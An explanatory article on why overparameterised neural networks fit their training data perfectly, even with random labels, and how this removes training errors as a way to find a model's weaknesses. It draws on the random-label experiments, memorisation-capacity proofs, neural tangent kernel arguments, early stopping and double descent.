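# Why overparameterised neural networks reach zero training error, and how this hides their mistakes

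## Training error, held-out error and overparameterised networks

An overparameterised neural network has more adjustable parameters than training examples. It can usually fit every training example, including mislabelled ones, which brings its training error to zero. This makes its faults harder to find, because the most direct way to learn where a model fails is to look at the examples it gets wrong, and the training data no longer contains any.

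### How a classifier learns from examples

A training set is a list of examples $(x_1, y_1), \ldots, (x_n, y_n)$, each pairing an input, such as a photograph, with a label, such as "waterbird". A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed set. A neural network computes this function with a long chain of simple arithmetic operations, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers in that chain. The network computes a score for every label and returns the one with the highest score.

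Training error is the share of training examples for which the classifier's prediction differs from the given label, even if that label is wrong. For example, if someone has labelled a gull as a landbird, a classifier that predicts "waterbird" has made a training error.

Error is hard to minimise directly because a small change to the parameters usually changes no answers, so there is no way to tell which direction would reduce the error. Training therefore uses a loss, a number for each example that falls smoothly as the score of the given label rises relative to the others. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one, and the loss on an example is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the given label. Ordinary training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss over the training set, a procedure that Hardt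 and Recht (2021) call empirical risk minimisation (ERM) in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*.

The search proceeds by gradient descent. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per parameter, each giving how fast the loss would change if that parameter moved. Every step goes a little way downhill:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \, \nabla_w \, \mathrm{loss}(f_{w_t}(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $w_t$ is the set of all parameters after $t$ steps, $f_{w_t}$ is the network with those parameters, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, or step size. Practitioners train networks with the stochastic version, in which each step uses one randomly picked example or a small batch of them. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained standard image classifiers for 300 to 350 epochs, so every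 photograph contributed to several hundred updates.

Nobody needs a classifier for photographs that already have labels. What counts is the error on new ones, and the standard way to estimate it is to keep some labelled examples out of training. Practitioners usually split their data three ways. They fit the parameters on the training set, choose between models or settings (how long to train, for instance) on the validation set, and estimate the final error on the test set. Examples that a model did not train on are held-out data for that model. The generalisation gap is the difference between a model's error on new data and its training error, which gives an identity:

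$$\text{error on new data} = \text{training error} + \text{generalisation gap}$$

The identity is a tautology, as Hardt and Recht say, but it is useful because it implies that when the training error is zero, the gap equals the error on new data. The training error then gives no information about how large that error is.

### Why training error was once a usable guide

Training error is a poor basis for comparing models, even tiny ones. Course notes from the University of Edinburgh compare a linear regression with a model that predicts the same number for every input. The constant model can never have a lower training error than the regression, even if the data are pure noise, because the regression includes the constant model as a special case, and fitting its extra parameters almost always reduces the error a little more.

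Statisticians expected a model with too many parameters to overfit, meaning that it would fit the accidents of one particular sample along with the pattern. As the model gained parameters, they expected training error to keep falling, while error on new data would fall at first and then rise, forming a U-shaped curve. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) cite a standard textbook for the corollary that zero training error is a sign of overfitting and that such a model will usually do badly on new examples, and they add that many people still held this view.

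For small models, though, training error was only mildly too good, and by an amount that one could work out. The lecture notes *Estimating Error and Selecting Models* give the correction for linear regression:

$$\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{in}}] = \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{train}}] + \frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\,p$$

For linear regression fitted by least squares, $\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{in}}] = \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{train}}] + 2p\sigma^2/n$, where $R_{\text{train}}$ is the average squared error on the $n$ training examples, $R_{\text{in}}$ is the error on fresh labels drawn at the same inputs, $p$ is the number of input variables, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the labels. With 10 variables and 1,000 examples, the correction $2p\sigma^2/n$ is only 2% of the noise variance. When $p$ equals $n$, the fit passes through every training point, so the training error is zero however noisy the labels are, and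 the correction is the entire estimate of $R_{\text{in}}$. The formula still holds, but $\sigma^2$ is usually estimated from the residuals, the differences between the given values and the fitted ones. These are now all zero, so the training data can no longer be used to estimate $\sigma^2$.

A model with few parameters cannot fit every training example, so the ones it still gets wrong after training point to what it has not learned. If most of them are photographs taken at dusk, the developer knows to collect more of those.

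Belkin and colleagues give a rule of thumb that a network can fit its training data exactly once it has about as many parameters as training examples, multiplied by the number of classes if there are more than two. When they trained a simple network on 4,000 images of handwritten digits in ten classes, it reached an exact fit at around 40,000 parameters, which matches the rule. Ordinary image classifiers can have many more parameters than the rule requires. Hardt and Recht report a network with 1,649,402 parameters on CIFAR-10, a benchmark with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, which is about 33 parameters per photograph. It classified every training photograph correctly. On the test set it got 85.75% right with no special measures against overfitting, and 89.31% when the training procedure cropped the photographs at random.

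So the textbook warning was overstated, since a network that fits all its training data can still be a good classifier. But the same network had zero training error and a test error between 11 and 14%, so there were no training mistakes from which to guess which test examples it would get wrong. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues that this behaviour is not specific to neural networks, because simple linear models reproduce it.

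### Zero training error is not zero training loss

People often use "training error" and "training loss" interchangeably, which causes confusion about overparameterised networks. Error depends only on whether the network assigns the highest probability to the given label. Suppose a two-class network assigns that label a probability of 0.6. The error on that example is zero and the loss is $-\log 0.6$, or about 0.51. If further training raises the probability to 0.99, the error is still zero and the loss is about 0.01.

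A network that classifies every training example correctly still has a cross-entropy loss above zero. *Beyond Random Matrix Theory for Deep Networks* (2020) points out that this loss is zero only when the probability of the right label is exactly one, which would take infinitely large scores. The same paper describes a network with 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a remaining loss of about 0.001, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.999 for the given label.

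Developers commonly keep training a network after its training error reaches zero. Papyan and colleagues call this the terminal phase of training. They say it starts at the epoch when training accuracy reaches 99.9%, or 99.6% for the ImageNet dataset, because inconsistencies and wrong labels in several standard datasets sometimes prevent a perfect score. "Zero training error" in this literature can therefore mean an error of a fraction of a percent.

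Developers can also deliberately keep the training loss above zero while the network still reaches zero training error. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2020), in *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?*, replace the average loss $J$ with $|J - b| + b$, where $b$ is a small positive number that the developer chooses. When the loss drops below $b$, the sign of the gradient flips and training pushes the loss back up. As long as $b$ is not too large, the network can still fit every label. Ishida and colleagues found that this improved results on held-out data, and they blame the usual push towards zero loss for making networks overconfident. Papyan and colleagues, however, found that test error improved during the terminal phase, so it is not settled whether the extra training does harm.

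A network with no training errors still has a loss on each training example. Sorting the examples by this loss may help a little in finding the network's weak points, although the differences become very small as training goes on.

### A bird classifier with an empty error list

Suppose a developer trains a network on 1,000 photographs of birds, and it gets all 1,000 right. For 900 of them, the network relies on the shape of the bill and the build of the body, and it would have been right even if that photograph had not been in the training set. For the other 100, it relies on details of the single image, perhaps a branch in one corner. If the developer removed one of those 100 photographs and retrained the network, it would get that photograph wrong. This is called memorisation, which means that the network gets an example right only because the example was in the training set.

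The list of training errors is empty, and it would be empty whether the network had memorised all of the photographs or none of them. Slides from LMU's *Introduction to Machine Learning* describe the limiting case, in which a classifier is stored with its training data and returns the stored label for any input already in the store. Even a poor classifier modified this way has zero training error, but it does no better on new photographs than it did before.

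If most of the 100 memorised photographs show herons at dusk, the network will probably fail on the next heron at dusk, and the developer would want to know that. With a smaller model, some of those heron photographs would have appeared in the list of training errors.

### The Waterbirds dataset

Waterbirds is a real dataset with much the same structure. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) to test whether image classifiers rely on the background instead of the bird. They cut birds out of photographs from CUB, a collection sorted by species, and pasted each one onto a scene from another collection, Places. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, puffins and mallards, "waterbird", and all other species "landbird". The water scenes are oceans and natural lakes, and the land scenes are bamboo and broadleaf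 forests.

In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind appear on the matching background. That makes the background a spurious feature, one that goes with the label in the training data but not in general. There are 4,795 training images, and *ExMap* (2024) gives the size of each group:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

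By the counts in this table, a rule that uses only the background would classify 4,555 of the training images (95%) correctly. The other 240 all show a bird on the "wrong" background, so anyone who looked through these errors would quickly see the problem. An overparameterised network could follow the same rule and also memorise the 240 exceptions, leaving no training errors to examine.

Unlike the training set, the validation and test sets split each kind of bird evenly between land and water, so the background rule would score 50% on them. *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) gives their sizes as 1,199 and 5,794 images. Sagawa and colleagues balanced them because the rare groups would otherwise have been too small to measure. When they report average test accuracy, they weight the groups by their shares of the training set, so the average can be high even if accuracy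 is very poor on the group with 56 training images.

In an ordinary project, developers would draw the validation set at random from the same skewed collection as the training data, so a validation set of 1,199 images would contain about 14 waterbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that tuning a model for its worst group would be harder and noisier under those conditions. Waterbirds is also deliberately artificial. It is useful for checking whether a method can detect reliance on a known spurious feature, but it doesn't show how common such features are in unaltered data.

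Networks can reach zero training error even on randomly assigned labels, so a perfect fit is no evidence that a network has found a pattern. Many perfectly fitted networks predict well on new data, but training error cannot distinguish them from those that don't. Other checks computed from outputs on the training set lose much of their value for the same reason. The problem is worst for small groups, such as the 56 waterbirds on land, because a good average hides their failures. Predicting each training example with a model that was not trained on it recovers some of the lost information. These predictions help find wrong labels and failing groups, but they can miss mistakes caused by a skew that the held-out examples share with the rest of the data. Large language models need separate treatment because they fit some parts of their training data far more closely than others.

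## How networks fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the label of each of the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10 with one drawn at random from the ten classes. A photograph of a dog might now be labelled "aeroplane". About nine labels in ten were wrong, and nothing in a photograph predicted its label. Ordinary image classifiers still reached zero training error, or very nearly, with the same training settings as with the correct labels.

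"Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization", presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2017, adapts a statistical method called a randomisation test. The test runs the same procedure on real data and on a copy whose pattern the experimenter has destroyed. A measurement that comes out the same on both, as training error does, cannot be evidence of the pattern.

### The randomisation test

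Zhang and colleagues trained networks on six versions of the data:

- the original photographs with their true labels
- the original photographs, with each label redrawn at random with probability $p$
- the original photographs with entirely random labels
- photographs with their pixels shuffled, using one fixed shuffle for every image
- photographs with their pixels shuffled differently for each image
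- images of pure random noise, with the same mean and variance as the real ones

The networks fitted all six. The table gives Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results for four networks trained without special measures against overfitting. Inception and AlexNet are reduced versions of well-known image classifiers, and the other two are plain networks with 512 units in each hidden layer.

| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
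|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

All four networks also reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels. Training Inception on random labels instead of true ones therefore left its training error unchanged, while its accuracy on new photographs fell from 86% to 10%, which is what guessing achieves with ten classes.

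The partly corrupted labels are closer to what a developer might have in practice. Inception fitted the training set perfectly at every level of corruption, but its test error rose steadily towards 90% as corruption increased. The networks evidently learned whatever pattern remained and memorised the exceptions. A developer with a fifth of their labels wrong would see the same training error as one whose labels were all correct.

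The result nearly holds for ImageNet, a collection of 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 classes. A larger Inception network reached 95.20% accuracy on the training set with random labels, and 0.11% on the test set. Zhang and colleagues had not adjusted any settings for the random labels, and they think some tuning would probably have raised the training accuracy to 100%.

Random labels slowed training by only a small constant factor. The loss took longer to start falling, and then fell quickly. The networks began to fit images of pure noise sooner than real photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because two noise images differ more than two photographs of the same kind of object, which makes it easier to give them different labels.

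### Regularisation at ordinary strength

Developers use standard methods, known as regularisation, to try to stop a network from overfitting to noise in its training data. Weight decay penalises large parameters, dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, and data augmentation alters each image at random every time the network trains on it.

Regularisation mostly did not prevent networks from fitting random labels. With weight decay at its default strength, Inception and a network with three hidden layers still fitted random CIFAR-10 labels perfectly, and a network with one hidden layer reached 99.21% training accuracy, but AlexNet failed to converge. On ImageNet, dropout and weight decay together lowered training accuracy on random labels from 95.20% to 91.18%. With data augmentation, Inception needed longer training and a change to one setting, but it then reached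 99.93% with random cropping and 99.28% with random flips and rotations.

These results apply to ordinary amounts of regularisation. A heavy enough penalty on the parameters would prevent any network from fitting random labels, but would presumably also make it perform badly on true ones. Regularisation improves accuracy on new data. Removing all of it from the ImageNet network trained on true labels lowered test accuracy from 77.84% to 59.80%, which is still about 600 times the accuracy of guessing. Zhang and colleagues conclude that regularisation is neither necessary for good predictions on new data nor enough to guarantee them.

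### Why two standard guarantees become useless

Learning theory had offered guarantees that a model with low training error would also do well on new data. Many of them depend on how flexible the set of available models is. Rademacher complexity measures this by how well the models can fit coin flips. For a set $\mathcal{H}$ of classifiers that answer $+1$ or $-1$, it is

$$\text{average over all coin flips of} \quad \max_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \ \frac{\sigma_1 h(x_1) + \cdots + \sigma_n h(x_n)}{n}$$

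Each $\sigma_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$, decided by a fair coin flip, and the classifier that matches the flips best attains the maximum. The complexity is 0 if $\mathcal{H}$ contains a single classifier, which matches half the flips on average, and 1 if $\mathcal{H}$ contains a perfect match for every possible sequence of flips.

The standard guarantee for two classes is that, with high probability, the error on new data is at most the training error plus the Rademacher complexity plus a term that shrinks as $n$ grows. If the complexity is 1, this only guarantees that the error rate is below some number larger than 1, which is true of any classifier. Zhang and colleagues used ten classes in their experiments, but they expect networks to fit random labels for two classes as well, which would make the complexity about 1. The VC dimension, an older measure based on the largest set of inputs that the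 models can label in every possible way, gives no useful guarantee for the same reason.

Uniform stability measures how much a training procedure's predictions can change when one training example is swapped for another. If the change is always at most $\beta$, the expected generalisation gap is also at most $\beta$. But $\beta$ is a worst case that depends only on the procedure, so it must hold for random labels as well as true ones. The gap on random CIFAR-10 labels is about 0.9, so $\beta$ must be at least about 0.9, which is too large to explain a gap of 0.14 on the true labels.

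The argument applies to any guarantee that ignores the labels. Guarantees may still be possible if they take the labels into account or cover only the networks that training is likely to reach. *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2021) republished the work in *Communications of the ACM* and added a survey of later research. Researchers had derived tighter bounds, studied how the training procedure favours some solutions, and described double descent, in which test error can fall again as models grow past the size needed for a perfect fit. In the survey, Zhang and colleagues still call a full mathematical account of deep learning "challenging".

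The republished paper also informally defines effective capacity as the size of the set of models that a training procedure can reach. This set may be much smaller than the set of models the network can represent. A network can fit random labels only if suitable parameters exist and training finds them, and these two conditions need separate explanations.

### A two-layer network that fits any labels

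It is easy to prove that suitable parameters exist. Zhang and colleagues show that for any $n$ distinct inputs, each a list of $d$ numbers, a two-layer network with $2n + d$ parameters can produce any $n$ labels. The network is

$$c(z) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j \max(a \cdot z - b_j,\ 0)$$

The network first combines the $d$ numbers of the input $z$ into one number, $a \cdot z$, using the $d$ weights in $a$. Each of the $n$ hidden units then subtracts its own bias $b_j$ and replaces a negative result with zero. This replacement is called a ReLU (rectified linear unit), and most image classifiers use it. Finally, the network multiplies each unit's result by an output weight $w_j$ and adds up the products. In total, it has $d$ weights in $a$, $n$ biases and $n$ output weights.

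The proof has three steps.

1. Choose $a$ so that the projections $x_i = a \cdot z_i$ are all different. Two distinct inputs have the same projection only if $a$ is at right angles to their difference, so a randomly chosen $a$ works with probability one. Number the examples so that $x_1 < x_2 < \cdots < x_n$.
2. Place the biases between the projections, so that $b_1 < x_1 < b_2 < x_2 < \cdots < b_n < x_n$. The first example now activates only the first hidden unit, the second activates the first two, and so on.
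3. Solve for the output weights. The network's outputs on the training examples are $Aw$, where $A_{ij} = \max(x_i - b_j, 0)$. Every entry of $A$ above the diagonal is zero and every entry on the diagonal is positive, so $Aw = y$ has exactly one solution for any labels $y$. One can find the weights one at a time, from the top row down.

Suppose there are three examples with projections 1, 2 and 3, biases 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and labels 1, −1 and 1. The equations are

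$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 & 0 \\ 1.5 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 2.5 & 1.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} w_1 \\ w_2 \\ w_3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The top row gives $w_1 = 2$. The middle row becomes $3 + 0.5\,w_2 = -1$, so $w_2 = -8$. The bottom row becomes $5 - 12 + 0.5\,w_3 = 1$, so $w_3 = 16$. If the third label were −1 instead, $w_3$ would be 12 and the other two weights would stay the same. Each new example adds a hidden unit whose output weight can correct whatever the earlier units produce for that example.

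The output matches the labels exactly at the three training points but varies widely between them. At a projection of 2.5, halfway between examples labelled −1 and 1, the output is −4.

The experiments used CIFAR-10 photographs cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, so $d$ is 2,352 and $2n + d$ is 102,352. The Inception network has about 16 times as many parameters. The theorem doesn't apply to Inception directly, since it concerns one two-layer design, but it makes the experimental result less surprising. Zhang and colleagues also give a deeper version of the construction, which spreads the hidden units over several layers and keeps the number of parameters proportional to $n + d$.

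### Fitting labels with fewer parameters than examples

*Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers* (Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie, 2018) later proved that a three-layer network needs only about $\sqrt{N}$ hidden units to fit arbitrary labels on most datasets of $N$ examples. This reduces the number of units but not the number of parameters, because two hidden layers of $\sqrt{N}$ units each have $N$ connections between them.

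Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, reduced the number of parameters needed to fit $N$ examples to about $\sqrt{N}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Their network is only 12 units wide but very deep, and it stores many examples in the digits of a single weight. Like Zhang and colleagues, they first project the inputs onto a line. They then divide the line into about $\sqrt{N}$ intervals, each containing about $\sqrt{N}$ examples. For each interval, they write the positions of its examples one after another as the binary digits of one large integer, and the labels as the digits of another. Given an input, the network retrieves the two integers for its interval, reads the stored positions one by one until it finds a match, and outputs the corresponding label.

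In this construction, each weight needs about $\sqrt{N}$ bits. This is unavoidable, since $N$ random yes-or-no labels contain $N$ bits of information and the parameters have to hold them. Vardi and colleagues prove that any network with substantially fewer parameters than examples must have such long weights. Ordinary networks store each weight in 16 or 32 bits, so the construction differs greatly from networks used in practice. It also needs a minimum distance between the inputs. If they can be arbitrarily close together, the number of parameters has to grow in proportion to $N$ again.

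*Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (Yang and Yang, 2026) shows how width and depth trade off. If the inputs are not too close together, a network of width $W$ and depth $L$ needs $W^2L^2$ to be roughly at least $N$ to fit $N$ examples. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a network of width 10 would need a depth of about 100 to fit a million examples, and would have about 10,000 parameters. A network of width 100 would need a depth of only about 10, but would have about 100,000 parameters.

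So a network can fit random labels without having more parameters than examples. But these constructions all use weights that the mathematician picked, so they don't explain why gradient descent, starting from random weights, also reaches a perfect fit.

### Why gradient descent finds a fit

The best available explanation follows the network's predictions during training instead of its parameters. Suppose that the network outputs one number per example and trains on the squared loss, $\frac{1}{2}\sum_i (f_w(x_i) - y_i)^2$. Let $r_i = f_w(x_i) - y_i$ be the residual on example $i$. A step of gradient descent on the whole training set changes the parameters by $-\eta \sum_j r_j \nabla_w f_w(x_j)$. If the step is small, the prediction on example $i$ then changes by about $-\eta \sum_j K_{ij} r_j$, where

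$$K_{ij} = \nabla_w f_w(x_i) \cdot \nabla_w f_w(x_j)$$

The kernel matrix $K$ thus records how much a correction to one example's prediction also moves another's. Writing the residuals as a vector gives

$$r(t+1) = (I - \eta K)\, r(t)$$

Suppose that $K$ stays the same throughout training. Each of its $n$ eigenvectors is a combination of the training examples, and each training step multiplies the residual along the eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ by $1 - \eta\lambda_k$. If $K$ is positive definite, meaning that all its eigenvalues are above zero, and $\eta$ is less than 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue, every part of the residual shrinks towards zero. The labels affect only where the residual starts, so gradient descent fits any labels, true or random.

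The number of parameters matters because each gradient in the formula for $K$ has one entry per parameter. With fewer parameters than examples, the $n$ gradients cannot all be linearly independent, so $K$ has at least one eigenvalue of zero, and the part of the residual along the corresponding eigenvector never shrinks.

The equation explains the slowdown on random labels too. Take two similar photographs, with

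$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and a step size of 0.5, starting from predictions of zero. The eigenvalues are 1.8, for moving both predictions the same way, and 0.2, for moving them apart. If both labels are 1, one step removes 90% of the residual. If the labels are 1 and −1, a step removes only 10%, and it takes 22 steps to get as far. Similar photographs usually have the same true label, but random labels often differ between them, and the network has to learn those differences along the slow directions. If the photographs were identical, the smaller eigenvalue would be zero and the network could never fit both labels.

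Arora, Du and colleagues tested this in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2019), using pairs of classes from CIFAR-10 and from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The true labels lay mostly along the eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, while random labels were spread almost evenly over all of them. When the researchers built labels that lay entirely along the eigenvector the network learns most slowly, training was even slower than with random labels.

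They also derived a bound on the error on new data that does depend on the labels. For a very wide two-layer network, the error is at most about $\sqrt{2\,y^\top K^{-1} y / n}$, where $y$ is the list of training labels. This bound is large when much of $y$ lies along slow directions, and in the experiments it rose with the share of random labels, roughly in step with the test error. It avoids the problem with Rademacher complexity because it covers only networks close to the starting weights, and how far the weights must move during training depends on the labels. It can be computed before training, so a perfect fit does not affect it, which is unusual for a check that uses only the training data.

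### How far the proofs reach

In real networks, $K$ changes during training, so the argument needs a proof that it does not change too much. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) gave $K$ its usual name and proved that it stays constant during training in the limit of infinitely wide layers. At finite width, $K$ depends on the random starting weights and changes as training updates the weights.

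In *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018) studied a two-layer ReLU network of finite width. They proved that the limiting matrix is positive definite as long as no two inputs point in the same or opposite directions, which is true of most real datasets. In a very wide network, each hidden unit's weights need to change only slightly for the predictions to change a lot. Most units therefore stay on or off for the same examples as at the start, so $K$ stays close to its initial value and the training loss falls exponentially to zero.

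Two other papers from 2018 cover deep networks. *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* builds up the corresponding matrix layer by layer. In *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, Allen-Zhu, Li and Song proved that stochastic gradient descent can reach 100% training accuracy in time polynomial in the number of examples and layers, if the network is wide enough and no inputs are degenerate.

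The weak point of the proof by Du and colleagues is the width it requires, which is of order $n^6/\lambda_0^4$, where $\lambda_0$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting matrix. For CIFAR-10, $n^6$ alone is about $1.6 \times 10^{28}$, while the Inception network that fitted random labels has 1.6 million parameters in total. Small experiments match the prediction at much lower widths, though still with many hidden units per example. In *A Comparative Analysis of the Optimization and Generalization Property* (2019), a two-layer network with 10,000 hidden units, or 200 per example, fitted 50 random labels exponentially fast at all six scales of starting weights tested.

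The approximation also leaves out the learning of new features, which is much of what makes real networks useful. If $K$ hardly changes, the hidden layers hardly change either, and the network only learns a new way to combine the random features it started with. The residual equation is also specific to the squared loss, whereas most classifiers train on cross-entropy. The approximation therefore explains well why networks can fit random labels and why this takes longer, but it does not describe in detail how a network like Inception does it.

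Hardt and Recht point out that even a proof that training succeeds on both true and random labels may not help explain why a network predicts well on new data.

### Useful features from random labels

Training a network on random labels without augmentation damages its internal features. Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues measured this in *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022). They removed a network's last layers and classified each test photograph by its nearest neighbours in the remaining layers' output, using the true labels. With ResNet18, a standard network, on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 40.6% before any training to 12.4% after training on random labels.

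Adding data augmentation raised the figure to 76.2%. The network had still fitted every random label and had never trained on the true ones. Training on true labels without augmentation gave 83.6%, only a little better. The same pattern appeared on two harder datasets and with a second type of network.

The researchers attribute this to the network's limited capacity. Augmentation turns each photograph into a practically endless supply of versions, all with the same random label. The network can memorise 50,000 images but not all their versions, so it has to learn that the versions of one photograph belong together. That requires features that stay the same under cropping and colour changes, and such features are also useful for recognising objects. When the researchers instead gave every version its own random label, the network could not fit them all in the time allowed once there were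 enough versions.

Another test replaced the altered versions with different photographs of the same class, again all sharing one random label. The network no longer learned useful features, and accuracy fell back to 12.4%. Learning useful features therefore depended on the versions being nearly the same image. With the altered versions, neither the training loss nor the quality of the features improved for about 3,000 epochs, and then both improved rapidly.

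Zhang and colleagues had already fitted random labels with augmentation (cropping, flips and rotations), although Anagnostidis and colleagues write that earlier random-label experiments had left it out. But Zhang and colleagues had looked only at training accuracy, not at the features. A fixed $K$ could hardly explain the new result, because it doesn't allow features to be learned.

The network as a whole still did no better than guessing at the true labels of new photographs, because its last layers had memorised the random ones. So we can infer little from zero training error on random labels, even about a network's internal features, which may be good or may be worse than they were before training.

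### What memorising networks predict on new images

*Memorization in image classification* (Attri and Guth, October 2026) tested whether networks that memorise the same random labels agree about images they have not seen. Such networks might, for instance, all give a new image the label of the most similar training image. Attri and Guth trained sets of 20 small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with different random starting weights but otherwise identical settings.

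Networks trained on true labels mostly made the same predictions on test images. Networks trained on random labels came to make almost identical predictions on the training images, but on test images their predictions differed more and became more confident as training went on. Across different starting weights, the predicted label for a given test image was spread evenly over the ten classes. This rules out the idea that the networks give a new image the label of the nearest training image, at least if they all measure similarity in the same way. It also means that high confidence is no sign that a network has learned anything. Disagreement between networks can be a warning sign, and checking for it does not require labels for the new images.

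The same study found that the width a network needs to memorise $n$ randomly labelled examples grew roughly as $n^{0.4}$. The number of parameters in these networks grows roughly as the square of the width, so the number needed grows as about $n^{0.8}$. This is closer to the proportional growth in the theorem of Zhang and colleagues than to the $\sqrt{n}$ that Vardi and colleagues achieved by storing many bits in each weight.

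A stranger finding concerns training time. One would expect a network to need at least as many passes through the data when it has more random labels to memorise, but it needed fewer. Attri and Guth found that the number of epochs needed to reach 95% training accuracy was well described by

$$t_{95}(n) = a + \frac{b}{n}$$

where $a$ was 10.3 for true labels, 34.7 for random labels and 29.4 for images made of random pixels. The value of $b$ was between 72,000 and 78,000 in all three cases. For random labels, this works out at about 59 epochs with 3,125 examples and 36 with the full 50,000. True labels needed about 12 epochs at full size, so random labels took roughly three times as long.

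Attri and Guth take this to mean that the network does not memorise each example independently, and that fitting some examples helps it fit unrelated ones. But each update used 108 examples, so an epoch had $n/108$ updates, and $b/n$ epochs is about 700 updates, whatever the size of the dataset. A simpler explanation may therefore be that the formula describes a fixed start-up period, common to all three tasks, followed by a fixed number of passes per example. That would produce the same curve even if fitting one example did not help the network fit others. The study does not identify the mechanism, and each point on the curves comes from a single training run.

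## What zero training error says about new data

Zhang and colleagues trained networks to zero training error, then tested them on new photographs. One network classified 86% correctly, another 51%, and one trained on random labels 10%. Training error therefore cannot show which of several perfectly fitted networks will do best on new data.

An overparameterised network can usually fit its training data exactly in many different ways. These fits agree on the training examples but can disagree on other inputs. How well the network predicts new data depends on which fit training finds and how that fit accommodates the noise in the labels.

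### Why not stop training earlier?

Developers often use early stopping, which means they end training when the error on the validation set stops improving. They can't use the training error to decide when to stop, because it usually keeps falling.

Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, calculated what early stopping gains in a linear network. A hidden set of random weights generates noisy labels, and the network tries to recover those weights by gradient descent. As with the kernel matrix $K$, training splits into separate directions, each with an eigenvalue $\lambda$ that sets how fast the network learns along it. If the network starts with all its weights at zero, the expected squared error on new data after training time $t$ is the noise variance plus the average, over all directions, of

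$$\sigma_w^2\, e^{-2\lambda t} + \frac{\sigma_\epsilon^2}{\lambda}\left(1 - e^{-\lambda t}\right)^2$$

Here $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance of the hidden weights and $\sigma_\epsilon^2$ is the variance of the label noise. The expression is the sum of the signal the network has not yet learned and the noise it has learned.

For a slow direction with $\lambda = 0.01$, $\sigma_w^2 = 1$ and a noise variance of 0.2, the expression is about 1 at time 10 and rises to 20 if training never stops. With a noise variance of 0.001, it is 0.82 at time 10 and falls to 0.10. So stopping early helps when the labels are noisy and hurts when they are clean. Advani and Saxe found that the best stopping time grows roughly with the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio.

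Training too long does damage along directions whose eigenvalues are small but not zero. These directions are common when the number of parameters is close to the number of examples. In a much larger network, the eigenvalues are either well above zero or exactly zero, and training never moves the weights along the directions where they are zero. Early stopping therefore helps larger networks less, and Advani and Saxe saw the same pattern in simulations of nonlinear networks. Stopping early can also make predictions worse if the examples the network has not yet fitted are rare rather than mislabelled, because fitting rare examples can improve its predictions.

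### The smallest exact fit

Suppose a linear model has two weights and one training example, with input $(1, 2)$ and label 5. The weights $(5, 0)$, $(3, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$ all fit it exactly, but for a new input $(0, 1)$ they predict 0, 1 and 2. Gradient descent starting from zero ends at $(1, 2)$, because every step adds some multiple of the training input to the weights. This is also the exact fit with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of squared weights.

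The same holds for any number of examples. If $X$ has one row per training input and $y$ lists the labels, the minimum-norm fit is

$$\hat\theta = X^\top (X X^\top)^{-1} y$$

*Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) describes it as well known that gradient descent from zero converges to the minimum-norm solution in overparameterised linear regression. Nobody has an equally simple description of the solutions that deep networks reach. Belkin and colleagues conjecture that ordinary network training also favours small norms, and their results are compatible with this.

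### Double descent

Belkin and colleagues tested minimum-norm fits on 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST. Their model computed $N$ fixed random features of each image and trained only the weights on those features. As $N$ grew, the test error first followed the textbook U-shape. It peaked at $N = 10{,}000$, where the model had just enough features to fit every example and predicted no better than guessing. With more features, the test error fell again, to below the lowest point of the U, a pattern called double descent. Every model from the peak onwards had zero training error, so training error gave no way to tell the best models in the experiment from those that were no better than guessing.

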